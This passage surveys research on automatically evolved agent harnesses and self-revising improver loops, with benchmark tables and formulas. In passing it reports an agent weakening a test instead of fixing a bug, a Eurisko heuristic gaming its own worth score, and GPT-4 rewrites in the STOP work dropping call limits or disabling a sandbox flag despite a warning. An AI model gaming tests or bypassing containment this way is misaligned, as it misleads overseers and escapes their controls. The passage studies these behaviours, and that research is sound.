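More recent searches are designed to find harnesses that also work on new tasks. *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) forbids edits that name a particular task or test, and code that reacts to words found only in particular tasks. New code must perform an action, such as running a test, while general advice goes in the prompt or memory. After each failure, the loop asks the agent where the harness hindered it and keeps only the complaints that the trace supports.

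In every round, one copy of the harness gets only code changes and another gets only text changes. The loop keeps the higher-scoring copy and adds any useful edits it finds in the other.

The researchers evolved a harness on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on the remaining 450. They used GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning switched off.

| Harness | 50 search tasks | 450 unseen tasks |
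|---|---|---|
| Bash only | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| Agentic Harness Engineering, 20 rounds | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| HarnessCompass, 5 rounds | 66.0% | 60.4% |

HarnessCompass gained 12 points on the tasks used in the search and 8.8 on unseen tasks, while Agentic Harness Engineering gained 9 and 3.1. The 8.8-point gain means about 40 more tasks solved, which is probably too many to be due to chance.

The unseen tasks were fairly similar to the old ones, though. All 500 come from the same 12 Python projects, and nearly half come from Django, a framework for building websites. The researchers also started from a minimal agent and did not compare their results with those of repeated sampling or a production harness such as Codex.

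Adding the method's parts one at a time showed that search scores can be a misleading guide to performance on unseen tasks. With only the ban on task-specific edits, the harness scored 62.0% on the search tasks and 58.4% on the unseen ones. When the loop also used the agent's complaints, the search score rose to 66.0% but the unseen score fell to 55.8%. Merging the two copies then raised the unseen score to 60.4% while the search score stayed at 66.0%.

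Mixing different kinds of task is another way to discourage memorisation. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* started from a 49-line harness and used new tasks from five benchmarks in each round. On held-out tasks from the same benchmarks, the harness gained 5.3 points with GLM-5.3 and 5.0 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. It did about as well as the hand-built Claude Code and Codex. Three separate searches with GPT-5.6 Sol finished within a point of one another.

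On five benchmarks not used in the search, the GPT-5.6 Sol harness scored an average of 12.5 points higher than the starting harness. Most of that gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, and scores on the other four changed little. The evidence for transfer to new kinds of task is therefore weak.

*TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies transfer between benchmarks. Its method compares a successful and a failed run of the same task and looks for the decision that made the difference. In one case, an agent had weakened a test instead of fixing the bug. The method turns the lesson into a trigger, which detects similar situations, and advice, which appears only when the trigger fires. It then replays each trigger on records of other tasks and drops any that would fire almost everywhere, or more often on successful runs than on failed ones.

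They collected these lessons from 100 coding tasks in SWE-bench Pro, froze the harness, and tested it on two other benchmarks, DeepSWE v1.1 and Terminal-Bench 2.1. They did this for three models, each in both a lightweight harness and its developer's own. All 12 scores rose, by 1.1 to 7.9 points. Several of these gains are small enough to be chance, but it's unlikely that all 12 scores would rise by chance alone.

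Wang and colleagues also tested on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and found no gain on unseen tasks, but the benchmark does leave some room for a better harness. The two studies used different models and search methods, and either difference could explain why their results differ.

### Which models write good harnesses

A harness evolved with one base model can help another. Zhang and colleagues moved their finished harness from GPT-5.4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 without changing it. Sonnet's score on the 450 unseen tasks rose from 70.2% to 73.6%, a gain of 15 tasks, compared with 40 for GPT-5.4. GEPA's prompts and the mathematics harness from Meta-Harness also helped models not used in their searches.

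*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models as proposers. Each spent up to 20 rounds using 160 tasks to improve a harness for the same base model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The study then scored the resulting harnesses on 448 different tasks from the same sources. The human-built row in the table combines three specialised harnesses, one for each area.

| Who wrote the harness | Search | Office work | General | Overall |
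|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| Human engineers | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

About four-fifths of GPT-5.6 Sol's overall gain came from search tasks. The starting harness had only a shell, and the model's most obvious improvement was to add tools for searching the web and reading pages. The models gained little in office work, where the agent needs more specialised procedures. On general tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the human-built harness by only two tasks out of 64, and each model had only one run.

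The choice of tasks probably makes the gains look larger than they would be in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues first tried 12 evolved harnesses on more than 2,300 tasks, then favoured tasks on which the better harnesses tended to score higher. This makes differences easier to measure, but it excludes much of the work that a better harness wouldn't improve. The 12 harnesses came from four models, three of which finished at the top of the ranking, so the selection may have suited the way those models build harnesses.

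Some proposers lost earlier gains because of poor record-keeping. The small model Qwen3.6-27B reached its best search score, 49.7, in round 10. In round 15, it added a faulty checking step that crashed the agent on 159 of the 160 tasks. It only partly repaired the harness and submitted a version that scored 45.4. Scores for identical code had already varied by 2.2 points, and the model attributed most of the remaining drop to noise. The loop could have avoided this loss by reverting to the best earlier version, as Kimi K2.7 Code did.

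The best harness was also expensive. GPT-5.6 Sol's own model calls cost over $500, whereas GLM-5.2 finished 2.8 points lower for less than $40.

### Whether separate gains can be combined

Even a good proposer may find improvements in different candidates and fail to combine them. Seyoum and Mittur (2026) studied this at the chip maker NVIDIA in *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification*. In each task, a simulated chip design has failed a test, and the agent has to search the logs and code and name the function responsible. Kimi K3 was the base model, Claude Opus 5 proposed the changes, and each harness had five attempts at each of 12 tasks.

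| Harness | Attempts finished | Correct attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved at least twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34 of 60 | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| Evolved, with rules about evidence | 58 of 60 | 20 | 9 | 6 |
| Later version, with rules about causes | 60 of 60 | 21 | 10 | 5 |

Limits on searching and reading stopped the agent from running out of time, so it finished 24 more attempts, but it gave only three more correct answers. This was on the same tasks used to evolve the harness, where a gain should be easiest to get.

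The later version kept the earlier rules and also told the agent to trace a fault from its source to the place where the test detected it. It solved one task that neither earlier harness could solve, but failed another that its predecessor could solve. Together, the two evolved harnesses solved 11 of the 12 tasks, but neither was better on every measure. Seyoum and Mittur could not determine the cause. The later harness's prompt was 47% longer, so the new rules may have interfered with the old ones.

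A much longer search with one attempt per task evaluated 958 candidates. By round 8, it had chosen a harness that solved three tasks, and no candidate replaced that harness in the next 91 rounds. Across the whole archive, 10 tasks were solved by at least one candidate. That total probably overstates how capable the candidates were, because even if each had just a 1% chance of solving a task, 958 attempts would almost certainly include a success.

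The rule for accepting candidates may also have limited the search. A new harness had to solve every task the current one had solved, plus at least one more. Suppose a better candidate solves each of the three old tasks 80% of the time. With one attempt per task, it has a 51% chance of solving all three, so the loop would reject it about half the time even if it always solved a new one.

One answer is to keep several specialised harnesses and send each task to the most suitable one, as HarnessX does. The loop must then predict which harness suits a task before seeing the results, and the 11-task total is calculated as if every prediction were correct.

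The same researchers had a better result on a public hardware design benchmark. With GLM-5.2 as the base model, an evolved harness solved 61 of 142 tasks, compared with 45 for the original. The agent could compile and simulate its code as it worked on these tasks, whereas in the debugging tasks it had to commit to a diagnosis without such checks. However, the 142 tasks were not a clean held-out set, because the search could use finished evaluations to choose later candidates.

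### Does a stronger model make the harness redundant?

If a harness mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses, its benefit should shrink as models improve. Huang and colleagues repeated their search with three base models, using GLM-5.2 as the proposer each time.

| Base model | Starting score | Evolved score | Gain | Gain as a share of the points still available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 | 18% |
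| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.7 | 43.5 | 13.8 | 20% |
| GLM-5.2 | 38.0 | 48.4 | 10.4 | 17% |

The gain in points fell as the base model became stronger, but each search recovered a similar share of the missing points. With Qwen3.7-Max as the proposer, however, the share was 16% to 17% for the two weaker models and 8% for GLM-5.2. Huang and colleagues ran a new search for each base model, so these results show only that the search works with all three, although they present them as evidence that evolved harnesses transfer between models.

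On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 4.8 gained less from a ready-made harness than the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra did, and more from being able to build its own. VISTA without memory raised Terra's score from 4.6 to 21.1 but didn't help Opus 4.8, which scored 44.3 in Claude Code and 43.3 in VISTA. Letting the models keep notes and write tools added 34 points for Opus 4.8 and 17 for Terra.

The multi-task searches followed the same pattern, since each model wrote its own harness. GLM-5.3 gained 5.3 points, while the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9, with an interval that included zero. GPT-5.6 Luna, which is weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, finished below its starting harness.

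A harness can't raise a benchmark score that is already perfect. VISTA reports perfect scores on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with Claude Opus 5.

None of these experiments tests an old harness on the next model in the same family, which is how a company would use it after an upgrade. The closest test moved a harness from GPT-5.4 to Claude Sonnet 4.6. On unseen tasks, the harness recovered 18% of GPT-5.4's missing points and 11% of Sonnet's. Sonnet is stronger and comes from a different developer, so we can't tell whether the harness was less necessary or a worse fit.

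### What separates the successes from the failures

A harness can fix many failures and still lower the score if it breaks tasks that the agent could already do. Suppose the original agent solves a share $p$ of the tasks. Let $r$ be the chance that the new harness solves a task the old one failed, and $q$ the chance that it fails a task the old one solved. Xia and colleagues write the change in score as

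$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,q,$$

which is positive only when

$$q < \frac{1-p}{p}\,r.$$

If the agent solves half of the tasks and the new harness fixes 45% of its failures, the harness can break up to 45% of its successes before the score falls. If the agent already solves 90% of the tasks, the same fix rate allows the harness to break only 5% of its successes. This is one reason reported gains are larger for searches that start from a bare shell than for those that start from a good harness.

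In one comparison, four methods evolved the same lightweight harness, using the same 100 source tasks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The evolved harnesses were then tested on DeepSWE, where the original harness scored 73.2%.

| Method | Points from newly solved tasks | Points lost on newly failed tasks | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 12.7 | 16.8 | 69.0% |
| Self-Harness | 13.3 | 13.0 | 73.5% |
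| RRSI | 11.5 | 11.2 | 73.5% |
| TransHarness | 13.0 | 9.7 | 76.4% |

All four methods fixed about the same number of failures, and their final scores differ mainly because some broke more tasks that the agent could already solve. Chance variation between runs accounts for part of both columns. TransHarness ran the comparison, and each method had its own search budget. Even so, the pattern suggests that a loop should test a new harness repeatedly on tasks the agent can already solve, as well as on its failures.

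The number of source tasks also made a large difference. Harnesses that TransHarness evolved from 25 and 50 tasks lowered the DeepSWE score by 3.2 and 2.4 points, while those evolved from 75 and 100 tasks raised it by 1.2 and 3.2 points. The smaller searches fixed about as many tasks as the largest one but broke more. Wang and colleagues had 45 search tasks, which may partly explain why their harnesses didn't transfer. But HarnessCompass succeeded with 50, so a small set can be enough when the search forbids task-specific edits and the new tasks come from the same projects.

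Useful feedback, as distinct from extra information, also matters. In the debugging study at NVIDIA, adding more chip terminology to the harness didn't help. The three versions with the added terminology solved an average of about 10% of tasks, compared with 14.6% for harnesses without it, and used about 30% more input tokens. The ARC-AGI-3 agents knew nothing about their games at the start, but every move showed them whether their latest idea was right.

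## Loops that revise their own improver

An evolved harness can help an agent on new tasks, but in most of the searches described so far it did not help the proposer, which used the same tools and instructions throughout. A self-revising loop lets the search rewrite the proposer as well.

If $h_t$ is the harness after round $t$ and $P$ is a fixed proposer, an ordinary loop computes

$$h_{t+1} = P(h_t).$$

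In a self-revising loop, the proposer also changes from round to round:

$$(h_{t+1}, P_{t+1}) = P_t(h_t, P_t).$$

In a self-revising loop, an edit in round 5 that helps the proposer read failure logs can help in every later round, and an edit that damages the proposer carries forward in the same way. An ordinary loop keeps the same proposer however many rounds it runs. That proposer has the same skill in round 500 as in round 1, and it will probably succeed less often because it has already made the easy edits.

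Xie (2026) proposes in *Dalek* a strict test for whether self-improvement belongs to the machine. The machine must be able to represent, build and pass on the rules that produce its successor. If those rules stay in outside software, the ability to construct successors belongs to that software. The systems in this section pass only partly, because people wrote some of the rules and did not let the search change them. The same is true of Promptbreeder, which evolves its mutation-prompts.

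### Eurisko and its heuristics about heuristics

The idea of a program that revises its own improver is much older than language models. Around 1980, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko as a successor to AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics using a fixed set of heuristics. Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so one heuristic could rewrite another.

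Eurisko's best-known success was in a tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller, in which players design a fleet of warships on a fixed budget. Its fleets won in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat went through the program's results between runs and removed bad ideas, and he credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko.

Eurisko gave each heuristic a numerical worth, and one heuristic gamed this score. It added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable, which raised its worth almost to the maximum.

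*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and John Seely Brown, 1984) explains why programs like AM stop finding useful concepts. AM made small changes to short Lisp programs, and because Lisp is so close to elementary mathematics, the result was often another meaningful concept. As the concepts became more complicated, their programs grew longer and fewer changes produced anything useful. Heuristics written in Lisp had this problem from the start because they were long, and a small change usually turned them into nonsense. Lenat therefore gave Eurisko a special language in which small changes to a heuristic were more likely to make sense.

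A language model largely avoids this difficulty, but it still has to be good enough to write a variation that works better.

### STOP, an improver that improves itself

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 in a loop that revises its own improver. Their improver is a short program that amounts to a small outer loop. It takes a solution to a problem and a function that scores solutions, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the highest-scoring one. Because the improver is itself code, it can take its own code as the solution to improve.

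That requires a score for improvers. If $D$ is a set of tasks, each with a scoring function $u$ and a starting solution $s$, and $L$ is the language model, the score of an improver $I$ is the average quality of the solutions it produces:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u, s, L)\big).$$

Each round then applies the current improver to its own code:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L).$$

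This takes a lot of computation, because every candidate improver has to run its own search before the loop can score it.

The main task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A program receives strings of ten bits, each with a label indicating whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program must predict the labels of new strings. In five runs with GPT-4, average performance on new puzzles rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement.

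GPT-4 generated several search strategies for the improver. One version from the tenth round kept the three best solutions found so far and switched between refining them and trying bolder changes, depending on which had recently worked better. Others improved a program one function at a time.

Zelikman and colleagues then took an improver that had done well on the noisy puzzle and tried it on five other tasks without further changes.

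| Task | Original improver | Self-improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| String puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying logical formulas (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network in two (maxcut) | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The gains suggest that the new improver was better at searching in general. GPT-4 saw only the improver's code and a general description of its score while rewriting it, so it couldn't tailor the improver to the noisy puzzle. But the result comes from one improver, which the researchers chose because it performed well, and all the tasks are algorithmic problems with scores that are quick to compute.

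Weaker models made the improver worse. With GPT-3.5, average performance fell over successive rounds, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. Performance also fell with Mixtral, an open model, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 started with a higher score than GPT-4 (65% compared with 61%), so the difference lay in how well each model could rewrite the improver.

One of GPT-3.5's failures can happen only in a self-revising loop. When most proposed changes did harm, the loop sometimes selected an improver that returned whatever solution it received. This improver scored comparatively well because it didn't make solutions worse. But it also returns its own code unchanged, so all improvement stops. Another bad improver replaced text at random in some lines of a program, which did little damage to a short solution but a lot to the improver's longer code.

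Zelikman and colleagues recognise that an improver can be good at the tasks without being good at improving itself. The loop selects for performance on the tasks and relies on the two abilities being correlated.

A proposer that can edit its own instructions can also remove limits from them. The first versions of the improver limited model calls, but later versions often omitted these limits for simplicity. In a separate test, 0.42% of GPT-4's 10,000 rewrites disabled or bypassed a flag meant to confine the code, and a warning did not reduce the rate.

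### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) described an ideal version of self-improvement, in which a program may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Nobody can prove that a new editing tool will help a language model fix bugs, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test on coding tasks.

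The search begins with a single coding agent, which has a command line and a basic tool for viewing and editing files. Each of the search's 80 iterations produces one new agent.

1. The loop picks a parent from the archive. High-scoring agents have better odds, and so do agents with few children. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. A language model reads the parent's code and the record of one of its runs, and describes one general improvement in the form of a software bug report.
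3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, just as it would fix any other program.
4. The loop tests the new agent on 10 tasks, then on more if it does well. On SWE-bench, the strongest agents face 200 tasks in all.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

For example, the original editing tool could only show or replace an entire file. Later agents could view selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. These tools let an agent make small changes to a large program more reliably, including changes to its own code.

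With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the base model, the best agent's score on SWE-bench tasks rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the score with o3-mini rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Selection had therefore inflated the gain, but most of it remained on the full benchmark. Some of the improvement probably came from test-time scaling, since the evolved agents made several attempts at a task and used another model call to choose one.

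The best SWE-bench agent also improved scores when run with other models. On 200 SWE-bench tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its search, the agent scored 28.9%, about double the original agent's score.

None of this shows that the agents became better at improving themselves. Zhang and colleagues assume they did, reasoning that a better coder should also be better at editing an agent's code. To test this, they had the original agent write every edit. The search still improved early on, but the gains soon tapered off and it finished behind the full system. A second variant, which had no archive and always built on the latest working agent, also did worse, because one bad edit made the next improvement harder.

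The result with the fixed editor is evidence for self-revision, but only for one part of the work. The evolved agents could get better at carrying out a request, but their edits could not improve how requests were chosen, because people wrote the step 2 instructions for diagnosing failures and the search could not change them.

The scale was also modest. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, so testing many repeat runs would be expensive.

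### Judging an agent by its descendants

Two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents. This gives some reason to doubt that coding skill and self-editing skill go together, because if they did, the highest-scoring agent should usually be the best parent.

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), Wang, Piękos and colleagues reported a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential to produce better agents. They therefore judged each agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes their theorem that, under certain assumptions, a machine that knew the true value of this clade measure could simulate the ideal Gödel machine. A working system has to estimate the value from the descendants it has already tested.

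An invented case shows the difference this can make.

| Agent | Own tasks solved | Tasks solved by descendants | Tasks solved by the clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 of 20 | 20 of 60 | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Q | 9 of 20 | 36 of 60 | 45 of 80 (56%) |

A search that uses the agents' own scores would favour P. The Huxley machine favours Q, whose descendants have done much better.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out the rule in detail. If an agent's clade has $n_s$ successes and $n_f$ failures, the loop draws a random number from the distribution

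$$\text{Beta}\big(\kappa(1+n_s),\ \kappa(1+n_f)\big)$$

and uses these draws to choose which agent to expand. The average draw is close to the clade's success rate, and the draws vary less as evidence builds up. A smaller constant $\kappa$ makes them vary more, so that uncertain agents get more chances. When the loop decides which agent to test, it uses the same formula with the agent's own results.

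The Huxley machine also limits how quickly the archive grows. It creates a new agent only when $N^{\alpha}$ is at least as large as the number of agents, where $N$ is the number of task attempts so far and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Otherwise, it uses the next attempt to test an existing agent. With $\alpha = 0.5$, 100 attempts would allow about 10 agents, and 400 attempts about 20.

Clade scores have two weaknesses. A new agent has no descendants, so its clade score initially depends entirely on its own score. Descendants also inherit their ancestor's code, so a high clade score may come from that code being good rather than from good edits.

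#### More evidence for each edit

Liu and colleagues' Mendel machine keeps the Huxley machine's selection rules but changes what the agent reads before it edits itself. In the earlier machines, the agent usually looked at one failed run. The Mendel machine adds two kinds of edit. In one, the agent compares its own runs on two tasks and looks for a weakness that affects both. In the other, it compares its run with that of an agent from another branch of the archive on the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the difference may show what to change. The agent then adapts the useful behaviour to its own code instead of copying the other agent's files.

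Suppose a failed task depends on eight parts of the harness, one of which is faulty. An editor who picks a part at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding the fault. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only three of those parts, the chance rises to one in three. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this and confirm in simulations that better diagnosis speeds up the search. But both results depend on the comparison identifying the right cause. If the two tasks failed for different reasons, looking only at the shared parts would mislead the editor.

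With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the base model, the Mendel machine raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same harness scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These are large gains in coding performance, but they don't measure how well the agents edit themselves. The new kinds of comparison are an advance in self-editing, but people devised them, not the loop.

### What Hyperagents can change

The assumption behind the Darwin machine does not hold outside coding, because getting better at judging research papers does not make an agent better at editing Python. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by putting two agents in one editable program. A task agent does the work that the evaluator scores, and a proposer agent edits the program, including its own code.

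The search can therefore improve the proposer directly, without relying on the task agent's skills to carry over. The table compares the editable parts of the three systems.

| Part of the loop | STOP | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that writes the edits | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Method for deciding what to improve | Editable | Fixed | Editable |
| Choice of parent | Always the latest version | Fixed rule | Fixed rule in the main experiments |
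| Evaluator and tasks | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Model weights | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

A hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling, control flow and number of model calls. It can't change the number of iterations or the time limit on each one.

The starting program is deliberately minimal. The task agent makes a single model call. The proposer has a command line, a file editor and access to earlier results, and its instruction is simply to modify any part of the code.

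### Results in four domains

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and report medians. On the full Polyglot benchmark, Hyperagents raised the score from 8.4% to 26.7%, using the same models and number of iterations as the Darwin machine. The Darwin machine had gone from 14.2% to 30.7%, so the gains were similar, even though the new proposer was not designed for coding.

A second set of runs covered two domains at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, the agent writes a reward function, code that sets the training goal for a simulated four-legged robot. The search used a walking task, while in the test the agent had to write a reward function that would train the robot to raise its body as high as possible.

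The table gives test scores after 100 iterations, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with a fixed proposer | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin machine, unchanged | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
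| Darwin machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The hand-made reward function rewards height, so the robot learns to stand as tall as it can. The reward functions from Hyperagents almost always taught it to jump, which scores higher. Jumping was no use in the walking task, so this is good evidence of transfer.

The paper-review gain overstates how much the agent's judgement improved. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, not because its model couldn't judge papers. One intermediate version accepted 99% of papers and scored 49%, so giving valid answers is enough to score about half. The improvement in judgement is closer to the difference between 49% and 71%.

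The ablation with a fixed proposer has a similar problem, because that proposer had only a one-line instruction. It usually failed to fix the answer format in 100 iterations, and letting the search edit the proposer improved results greatly. But the hand-adapted Darwin machine, which had detailed instructions for diagnosing failures, reached 0.590 and 0.348 in the two domains. Hyperagents had higher medians in both, but neither difference was statistically significant. Self-revision clearly improved a poor proposer, but it may have done little more than supply the instructions that a competent engineer would have written.

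In some runs, the proposer built its own tracker to compare scores across generations and its own memory to store its conclusions. One note recorded that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, and that version 64 was better balanced. After version 66 accepted 94% of papers and its accuracy fell to 52%, the proposer concluded that an earlier correction had gone too far and wrote stricter criteria for the next version.

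### Measuring the ability to improve

A rising task score does not reveal whether the proposer has improved, because a fixed proposer can also produce better agents over time. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the proposer separately. They freeze it, give it a starting task agent $A$, and let it create up to $k$ new agents from $A$ and its descendants. If $A^{*}$ is the new agent with the best validation score, the proposer's result is

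$$\text{imp@}k = S_{\text{test}}(A^{*}) - S_{\text{test}}(A).$$

For example, if the starting agent scores 0.20 on the test and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.55, the proposer's imp@50 is 0.35. Freezing the proposer prevents it from improving during the measurement. Choosing $A^{*}$ on different tasks from those used for the test keeps the winner's curse from inflating the result.

The researchers used this measure to test whether a proposer evolved on paper review and robotics would be useful in a new domain, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The grader sees a problem, a proposed solution and marking guidelines, and must choose one of four marks.

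First they had to choose which evolved hyperagent to move from each earlier run. They wanted one with strong descendants, not just a high score. If an agent has score $s$ and $m$ descendants, and descendant $j$ has score $s_j$ and comes $g_j$ generations later, the agent's growth score is

$$G = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} 0.6^{\,g_j}\,(s_j - s).$$

Later generations therefore count for less. Suppose an agent scores 0.5, its two children score 0.6 and 0.4, and a grandchild scores 0.7. The agent's growth score is $(0.06 - 0.06 + 0.072)/3 = 0.024$. Unlike the Huxley machine's clade score, the growth score subtracts the ancestor's own score, so an agent gets no credit for just passing on good code.

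The researchers then moved the whole hyperagent, only its task agent, only its proposer, or neither. The table shows imp@50 on the new task for each of the five runs.

| What they moved | Results of the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Proposer only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
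| Both parts | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

This is the section's most direct evidence that a search can produce a better improver. The moved proposers succeeded in every run on a task they had never seen, and the benefit did not depend on moving the task agent. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin machine gained almost nothing in the same test.

The new domain was partly familiar, though. Paper review and mathematics grading both require an agent to read a long text and return one of a few labels. The starting grader also scored zero because of its answer format. A proposer that had learned to check formats and watch for lopsided answers would have a large advantage, even if it had no broader skill at improving agents. A harder test would use two domains with less in common and a starting agent that already worked.

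The advantage also shrank when the search had more time. Zhang and colleagues ran the full self-revising loop on mathematics grading for 200 iterations. It reached a median of 0.640 when started from the moved hyperagents and 0.610 when started from the bare program, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience helped the search early on but has not been shown to raise its final level.

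Another experiment started the search from a transferred proposer and ProofAutoGrader, a good hand-made grader. After 200 iterations, accuracy had risen from 0.670 to 0.700 on the test questions and from 0.561 to 0.601 on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark gain came mostly because the new grader recognised partly correct solutions better. Evolved hyperagents can therefore improve a good system, but the gain was much smaller than when the search started from a broken one.

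### What the loop still leaves to people

The choice of parent is one of the parts that remained fixed in these experiments. If agent $i$ has score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working children, and $\bar{\alpha}$ is the average score of the best three agents, its chance of selection is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\bar{\alpha})}} \cdot \frac{1}{1+n_i}.$$

Suppose $\bar{\alpha}$ is 0.5. An agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 0.4 and has no children gets 0.27, so it is more likely to be chosen as the next parent despite its lower score.

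In a preliminary test, Zhang and colleagues let the hyperagents rewrite this selection rule, starting from random choice. In every run, the hyperagents soon wrote versions of a standard method that adds a bonus for options with few trials. The average score over paper review and robotics was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the hand-written rule. The differences were not significant, so the test shows that the system can write plausible selection rules, but not that they work better than random choice.

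The comparisons between methods also measure effort in iterations rather than computation. A hyperagent can make more model calls per iteration than the program it started from, limited only by time. A run of 100 iterations used about 84 million tokens, including about 33 million to write edits. Without a comparison at equal computation, it isn't clear how much of an evolved proposer's advantage comes from using more computation per edit.

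Zhang and colleagues call their results on repeated transfer "compounding", but in their November 2026 revision they state that the experiments do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The imp@50 test compares a bare proposer with an evolved one. To detect acceleration, they would need to measure a series of proposers and show that each step made the next one larger or reduced the resources it needed. In their runs, improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations, which they think may be due to the fixed tasks and evaluator.

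## Do the gains compound? The argument premise by premise

Compounding is a claim about a series of improvements, and a simple recurrence shows what the series would look like. Let $S_t$ be the agent's score after round $t$ and $g_t$ the gain in that round. If each gain is $r$ times the one before, then

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad g_{t+1} = r\,g_t.$$

Suppose an agent starts at 40% and the first round adds 8 points.

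| Round | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 1$ | $r = 1.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 48% | 48.0% |
| 2 | 52.0% | 56% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 54.0% | 64% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 55.0% | 72% | 86.1% |
| 5 | 55.5% | 80% | 105.7% (impossible) |

With $r = 0.5$, the gains add up to at most $8/(1-0.5) = 16$ points, so the score levels off near 56% however long the loop runs. With $r = 1$ the score climbs steadily, and with $r$ above 1 it accelerates.

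The ratio $r$ reflects changes in both the improver's productivity and the difficulty of finding further improvements. If productivity rises by a factor of $a$ each round and difficulty by a factor of $b$, then $r = a/b$ on a fixed budget. Gains accumulate when the loop keeps them but $a$ stays at 1. They compound when $a$ is above 1, because each round then makes the next round's gain larger than it would otherwise have been. Progress accelerates only when $a$ is also greater than $b$.

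With $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1.3$, for example, $r$ is about 0.92, so each gain is smaller than the last even though the gains compound. We therefore can't rule out compounding because gains shrink, or infer it because the score rises. Measuring $a$ requires giving the old and new improvers the same job, as the imp@50 test did.

### Why a percentage score can't show lasting acceleration

The last column of the table breaks down in round 5, and the middle one would break down in round 8. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, prove the general point for coding agents that revise their own work. Let $V$ be a quality score between 0 and 1, $z_0$ the first draft, and $\eta_t$ the least that round $t$ adds to the expected score. Then

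$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \leq 1 - V(z_0).$$

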